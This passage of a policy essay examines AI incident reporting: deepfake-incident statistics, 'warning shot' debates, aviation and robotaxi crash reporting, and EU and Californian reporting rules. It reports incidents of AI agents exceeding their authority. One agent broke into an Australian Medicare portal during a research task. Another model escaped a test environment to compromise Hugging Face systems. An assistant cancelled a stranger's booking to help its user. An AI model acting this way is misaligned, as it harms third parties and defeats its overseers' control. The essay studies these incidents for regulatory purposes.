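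In *AI risks are here*, Bracy (2026) reports a similar worry from Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Strait said officials need to know how often children ask chatbots about self-harm and how the chatbots respond. Otherwise, he said, "we will be left with horrible cases" and arguments about whether anyone could have prevented them.

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of people, continue to cause harm after individual scandals fade. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* examines 296 deepfake incidents reported between March 2017 and September 2025. The researchers tried to separate a rise in harm from a rise in use or publicity. They estimated use from the "stars" that programmers had given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code, halving the weight of each star every two years. They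 estimated publicity from Google searches.

After these adjustments, the level of incidents rose in March 2022 and remained elevated for the next 43 months, until the data ended. Unadjusted counts did not surge until 2023. The adjusted level never crossed the paper's threshold for an outbreak during those months, but it did not show a structural recovery either.

The persistence of reported incidents is better established than any explanation for it. GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure, because people who make deepfakes with a phone app don't need to use GitHub. The paper also links the change in March 2022 to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, which did not come out until 2023. A fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender did appear that month, and it may have made journalists more inclined to report deepfakes. The researchers' label for the 43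 months, "endemic unmitigated", is also debatable, because their full six-phase scheme would have classed such a moderate, slowly declining level as mitigated.

The researchers think the harm persists because no one can stop it. Uber could halt its test cars after the death in Tempe, but thousands of people had copied the deepfake tools before any regulator took an interest. The paper finds that incidents fell after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but not after the EU's AI Act or the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety that 28 countries and the EU signed in 2023. The TikTok result is weak evidence because there were so few incidents in 2020, but a platform can still take down a video even if nobody can recall the software that made it.

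Congress took this approach in May 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, after a valid request from the person shown. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, had campaigned for it after a classmate made fake nude pictures of her. Her story drew attention to a neglected harm and helped pass a rule that suited it. Platforms had until May 2026 to comply, so the paper's data end too early to show whether the law worked.

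### Waiting for a warning shot

Other risks, such as an AI system causing a global catastrophe, have no past cases, so there are no victims to testify and no rate to calculate. Many people who worry about this risk expect governments to act only after a "warning shot", an event that makes the danger believable without being a global catastrophe. Some openly hope for one. The Option Space quotes John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit: "I hope this year we get a warning shot."

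The newsletter looked at whether past warning shots had led to international agreements:

- **Three Mile Island, 1979.** Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but signed no treaty. The accident had done no harm across a border.
- **Chernobyl, 1986.** Fallout spread across Europe, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident only after Swedish workers had detected it. Within five months, countries had agreed two binding conventions, on early warning and on assistance.
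- **The ozone hole, 1985.** Scientists had warned about ozone loss in 1974, and industry had resisted regulation for a decade. A treaty followed in 1987, by which time the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes.
- **COVID-19.** Countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty. It has no direct enforcement powers, and the United States stayed out.

The Option Space concludes that an agreement is more likely if the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, a trusted institution already exists, governments' interests align and someone has a solution ready. AI falls short on several of these conditions. It has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which drafted the Chernobyl conventions, and experts could argue for months over whether a model, its user or a hacker caused a failure.

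These conditions are plausible, but the newsletter draws them from the same few cases it uses to support them. Its other nuclear example, the Fukushima accident of 2011, is hard to interpret. The accident had the same severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding plan, even though the agency still existed and the cause was clear, possibly because the conventions were already in place and left less to agree on. The ozone case also complicates the usual complaint about incumbents. DuPont stood to gain from a ban on the old chemicals once it could sell new ones, and its support helped make a very successful treaty possible.

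Some safety advocates advise one another to have proposals ready and to publicise the incidents that best support them. The taxi industry publicised incidents in the same way with its list of crimes by ride-hailing drivers, and Kuran and Sunstein would call both groups availability entrepreneurs. The advocates usually have no trade to protect, but they too wanted their rules before the incident happened. Preparation helps because a bill that experts have argued over for two years is likely to be better than one that legislators write in a fortnight. But an incident that suits a campaign is not necessarily good evidence of the danger. Advocates who present a minor failure as proof of a coming catastrophe may also find that fewer people listen when a serious one happens.

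### The Medicare breach

An incident on 19 June 2026, Australian time, may have been a warning shot. OpenAI had asked an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

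OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff did not see the email until the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the unauthorised access and for the company's response.

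Hollingworth (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. On 10 November he announced a new AI safety regulator and mandatory standards for the most advanced models. The standards would require rapid notification of incidents and security controls at every stage of a model's development, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also accepted advice to consider making it a criminal offence for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

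The breach resembles the case of the robotaxis in the closed construction zone, where nobody was hurt but the evidence of a fault was strong. The response might look distorted because Albanese himself called the direct effects minor, but an agent with an innocent task had hacked a government website without being told to, and OpenAI's models had gained access to at least four Australian government sites. In its official review, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the prime minister's department (PM&C) considers the breach important mainly for what it revealed about the country's readiness, and expects more such incidents.

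Some of the proposed measures do better than others on the counterfactual test. Security controls during development would have prevented the breach if they had kept the agent away from other people's systems. A duty to notify could not have prevented the breach, but it could have led to earlier notice. Australia already requires firms to disclose some intrusions within 72 hours, and a similar deadline for AI companies would have shortened the 83 days between the breach and the email by about 26. It would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks OpenAI needed to find the breach, because the deadline runs from discovery. Earlier notice would still have been useful, because other hackers could have used the same flaw in the meantime. Repairing the website beforehand would have been simpler than any of these measures, and PM&C also urges agencies to replace old technology.

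Australia was already preparing AI laws for 2027 when the breach became public, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The breach therefore didn't start the process, but it probably made the plans stricter. It is unclear how much of the November announcement would have come anyway.

Other people used the incident to argue for their own causes. The Straits Times quotes Abigail Boyd, a Greens politician who chairs a state inquiry into data centres, saying that planners should weigh the social harms of AI before they approve data centres. Refusing one in Sydney would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of Medicare, though there may be other good reasons to refuse it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked the government to set capability requirements for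 the people who test risky models and investigate incidents. Incompetent testers would be dangerous, but such requirements could also reserve the new work for people with qualifications that the society's members are likely to hold.

### What Congress was already considering

According to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that one of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two days later, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents.

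The bill's timing is misleading as evidence that the incidents prompted it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft framework on 4 June, before both the Medicare breach and the July disclosure. When the bill came out, Obernolte spoke of rapid progress in AI, catastrophic risk and clear rules for developers. Neither he nor his co-sponsor Scott Franklin named an incident in the remarks quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

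Campaigners were more explicit in an open letter of 16 September, in which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups told senators that "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts required a strong response. They asked for binding safety standards, independent evaluations and no weakening of state laws. The signatories ranged from AI safety groups to Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, so concern about advanced AI had spread beyond specialists. The letter predates the news of the Medicare breach and cannot have been a reaction to it, though less serious stories were already circulating. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian's AI assistant that cancelled a stranger's place in a fitness class to move its user up the waiting list.

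Attention did not quickly turn into law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The proposals did become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft would have overridden some for three years.

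The summer's incidents may have contributed to that change, but so may the midterm elections and more capable models. The incidents support some of the bills better than others. MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would have been too late to stop the agents that got into Medicare and Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still training or testing them. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, which gives it a better chance of catching such behaviour. A licensing rule like MONITOR's could still prevent worse incidents after release, but its supporters need other evidence.

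AI companies were using the same policy window. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim also worries that a weak law would close the window, because Congress seldom returns to a subject soon after legislating on it. If so, an incident could quickly produce a law that protects the public less than a slower process would have.

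## Turning incidents into usable evidence

Legislators who act within weeks of an incident usually have to rely on news reports and the company's own account. American aviation has separate institutions for investigating what went wrong on a particular flight and for tracking how often problems occur across all flights.

### The aviation model

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration then began asking pilots to report such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate them, has collected the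 reports.

NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA normally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Wei and Heim consider the system the best example of voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator. They also find that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine deters the people who know most about what happened from reporting it.

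When an aircraft crashes, the NTSB investigates. The airline and the manufacturer may send experts to help establish the facts, but the NTSB alone determines and publishes the probable cause. It cannot fine anyone, and the law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the courts and the FAA decide who is to blame. The NTSB also recommends changes. The Secretary of Transportation may reject a recommendation, but must answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons.

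NASA warns researchers that the incident reports it collects from pilots cannot show how common a problem is, because pilots choose whether to file them. The NTSB calculates accident rates from the hours and flights that airlines must report to the government. A single near miss can therefore lead to a warning for every pilot without being used to estimate how often such incidents happen.

Fatal airline crashes have become much rarer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, radar and training also contributed, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from investigations and near-miss reports. The system also failed in January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined records of 944,179 commercial flights there between October 2021 and December 2024. Airliners and helicopters had come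 within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, including 85 times within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data before the collision but had not moved the helicopter route.

### The American crash order

Driverless-car companies must already report crashes to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since June 2025, covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. A company must report a crash within five days of learning that someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For driverless systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing. Driverless-car companies must report lesser crashes by the middle of the following month if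 the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if their car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Even an unverified allegation of a crash triggers the duty to report. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

Companies previously had one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that its staff often did not follow up for several days, and that most companies contacted the agency directly about serious crashes anyway. The extra four days probably matter little if companies are candid when they make contact. Cruise was not candid in its first meeting with California's DMV, but a one-day deadline would not have fixed that.

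A larger gap is that the order defines a crash as physical contact. Waymo did not have to report driving past stopped school buses or into the closure near Burlingame, because its cars hit nothing. Blocking a fire engine does not count either, although NHTSA's head said in July 2026 that there was a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). NHTSA can investigate such events, but it has to hear about them from complaints, journalists or other agencies. In its May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to require near-miss reports because of the extra work for companies.

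It also declined to require companies to report mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), whose researchers found Waymo's crash rate to be much lower than human drivers', considers this a serious weakness. IIHS points out that companies need not disclose how far their cars drive or whether a person was supervising, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Its president, David Harkey, said the present system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

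NHTSA replies that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, and that it can ask for mileage once it investigates a company. But mileage would help it decide which companies to investigate, because the number of reports also depends on the size of the fleet.

Collecting mileage seems to require little extra work. NHTSA expects about 67 companies to report driverless crashes, allows two hours for each report, and estimates the total work under the order at 19,208 hours a year. If each company also spent two hours a month reporting its mileage, that would add 1,608 hours, or about 8 per cent. Separating the miles by city, type of road and presence of a human driver would take longer. However, Virginia's transport department, VDOT, told NHTSA that California already requires operators to report their mileage to the state, so companies can evidently do some of this.

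NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, but companies may ask the agency to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. These are among the details outsiders most need to tell a fleet-wide fault from bad luck. The 2025 rule changes also make trends harder to interpret. If another driver lightly bumps a stationary robotaxi, the company usually no longer has to report it, so the number of reports could fall without any improvement in safety.

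### Article 73 and SB 53

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or access to essential services. A serious incident is one that causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, requires the company to report to the authority in the country where the incident happened and then investigate its own system. The company must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could hide the cause. This last requirement would be useful in any reporting law, because a company can change software within hours.

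Companies do not yet have to report incidents involving high-risk AI. The amended *Article 113* postpones the rules that define high-risk systems. It does not name Article 73, but the reporting duty in that article depends on those definitions. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which made the change, attributes its amendments to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Those are better reasons to delay safety requirements than to delay incident reports, because the reports could have shown which requirements mattered most.

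The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) states that the rule is meant both to detect risks early and to ensure accountability. Wei and Heim's findings suggest that doing both will be difficult, because a company must report to an authority that can act against it. A separate confidential channel for engineers, run by a body that cannot punish anyone, would fit the aviation model better.

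Article 73 would also not cover most of the incidents that have shaped AI policy in America. Cars come under separate European rules, and a companion chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. Providers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on advanced models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It also covers deaths and injuries caused by loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to one, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation would not normally qualify. A breach like the one at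 Medicare probably would not qualify either, because it injured nobody, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

| | NHTSA's order | EU Article 73 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A crash with automation on | Serious harm or a rights breach linked to a high-risk system | A critical safety incident |
| Recipient | NHTSA | National authority | Office of Emergency Services |
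| Deadline | 5 days, or the middle of the next month | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Exposure | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Publication | Individual reports, monthly | Not required by the article | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |

None of the three rules would let an outsider calculate an incident rate. For chatbots, regulators could ask for monthly totals of users and conversations by age group, without revealing anything about individuals. SB 53's yearly summary also won't help other developers much if it leaves out how a failure happened. In aviation, a description of the mistake with the names removed is often the most useful part of a report.

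### Panels of experts

Regulators often have to decide what to do before they know reliably how often a harm occurs. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes that panels of experts judge which of six phases a type of harm has reached, as health agencies did during COVID-19 when case counts were incomplete. The panel would consider incident reports, press attention and estimates of exposure, along with its members' knowledge of the technology. The paper rejects automatic triggers based on counts because its own statistical models were inadequate by themselves.

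The appropriate response would depend on the phase. Regulators might only monitor a rare new harm more closely, while a harm growing faster than use could justify mandatory reporting or audits. The scheme also has a phase for harms with no recorded cases, which the paper defines as an absence of evidence, not proof of safety.

Such judgements need care, as an example in the paper shows. The AI Incident Database published a blog post saying that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". A formal panel would at least have to show its evidence, but its conclusions would carry even more weight, including when they were wrong.

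The paper's phase judgements are preliminary. A good test would be to give several panels the same incomplete data on self-driving cars and see whether they agree with one another, and with a panel that also has the official crash reports and mileage. Panels would also need rules on conflicts of interest, because many of the people who know most about robotaxis work for Waymo or its competitors, and therapists would have a stake in judgements about therapy chatbots. Without such rules, a panel could end up protecting its members' interests, as a licensing board can.

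### Safeguards against hasty or protective rules

**Expiry and review.** An expiry date forces legislators to vote again after the alarm has faded. The USA PATRIOT Act set 16 surveillance provisions to expire in 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. But when one of the remaining provisions came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records under it, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme. Expiry seems to help most when new information has emerged since the law passed, so there is reason to combine it with a duty to collect data.

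NHTSA's crash order also lapses after three years unless the agency renews it. Experience with the order led to a 2025 revision that cut the estimated paperwork by more than a third. A 2026 review drew fourteen comments and led to no changes, and the agency now plans to make the order a permanent regulation. Slivinski (2025) describes reviews of licensing boards as mostly rubber stamps, some involving only a cursory financial audit. That paper, *The Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards*, was written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes most licensing. States have repealed only a small share of their licensing rules, which is consistent with Slivinski's account.

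**The same outcome standard for people and machines.** Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard lets a robotaxi compete if it is safe enough, whereas the Teamsters' proposal would require a human operator however safe the car was. The British government planned to have the full system running in 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule on performance tests for automated driving and measures to track safety outcomes.

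An equal standard would be harder to apply to advice. Regulators would need to know how often human therapists' clients get better or worse, while licensing boards mainly check qualifications and handle complaints. Collecting data on outcomes could embarrass some licensed professionals, but without it a state cannot show that a chatbot is worse than a therapist.

**Competition review.** The Supreme Court's 2015 decision on licensing boards, *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, arose from a dispute over teeth whitening. Dentists offered the service, but non-dentists in shopping malls charged less. The state's dental board, on which practising dentists held most of the seats, sent the cheaper providers more than 45 letters telling them to stop. It also wrote to mall managers, recommending that they evict these providers. The Court upheld the antitrust ruling against the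 board because the state had not actively supervised the board.

Slivinski found that by 2025 no state had reduced dentists' control of the boards in response to the decision, and three had given more seats to people with conflicts of interest. But counting seats doesn't capture every response, since a state can also comply by supervising a board more closely. Mississippi did so in 2017, when it created a commission of elected officials to review new board rules.

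The decision also helped Teladoc, which offers medical consultations by phone and video and so, like AI, gives advice without an in-person visit. In 2015 Teladoc sued the Texas Medical Board over a rule that generally required a doctor to see a patient in person before prescribing. A federal judge blocked the rule, and in 2017 the Texas legislature dropped the requirement. The legislature might have acted without the lawsuit, but the suit kept the market open until it did.

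Competition review would not cover the Illinois therapy law, because antitrust law generally does not apply to legislation passed by a state. It could apply if a board of practising doctors decided, without supervision, that an existing law on medical practice already barred chatbots from discussing symptoms.

Utah runs supervised trials in which some companies can offer services that its ordinary rules would forbid, if they accept oversight and share data. Its Supreme Court began such a programme for legal services in 2020, and early reports showed few complaints relative to the number of services provided. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because people who get bad legal advice may never find out.

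In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software continues without routine review. If they found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors. Because the first check can miss rare errors, doctors should keep reviewing a random sample afterwards. A trial like this records both the number of errors and the number of renewals checked, which neither a ban nor an unregulated launch would reliably do.

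### Problems with relying on measurement

One objection is that companies control the data. Fines for false reports deter a company only if it might be caught, so regulators need other sources. Wei and Heim describe how poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state agencies all report harm from pesticides, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to conceal a problem. Hospitals, coroners and schools could likewise report harm from chatbots. They could not supply the number of conversations, so a regulator would also need the power to demand and audit company records. NHTSA declined to require independent verification of crash reports partly because verification would delay them. It could avoid the delay by accepting reports at once and checking a random sample later.

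Companies and officials can also use a demand for more data to delay action. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a correction the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and in March 2019 a second one crashed, killing 157 people.

Regulators can guard against this by deciding in advance how much evidence each kind of action needs. Good evidence of a dangerous fault should be enough for a narrow, temporary restriction, while a permanent ban on a product should require a comparison with whatever people would use instead. The FAA came closer to this approach after the 2025 collision in Washington. It restricted helicopters near the airport within days and made restrictions permanent that March, after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB,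 which was still investigating. California's narrow and reversible freeway ban on Waymo also fits this approach.

Some harms, such as reactor meltdowns, are too rare or too catastrophic for regulators to wait until there are enough cases to count. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated how likely serious equipment failures were to damage the reactor core. A pump failure with a one in 1,000 chance of damaging the core therefore counts for much more than one with a one in a million chance, even though neither hurt anyone.

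These estimates depend on detailed models of how a reactor fails. Nobody has an equally good model of how an AI agent's misbehaviour could become a catastrophe, so putting a probability on the Medicare breach becoming one would be little more than a guess. Investigators could still establish which safeguards the agent got past, which ones held, and whether other agents had the same access.
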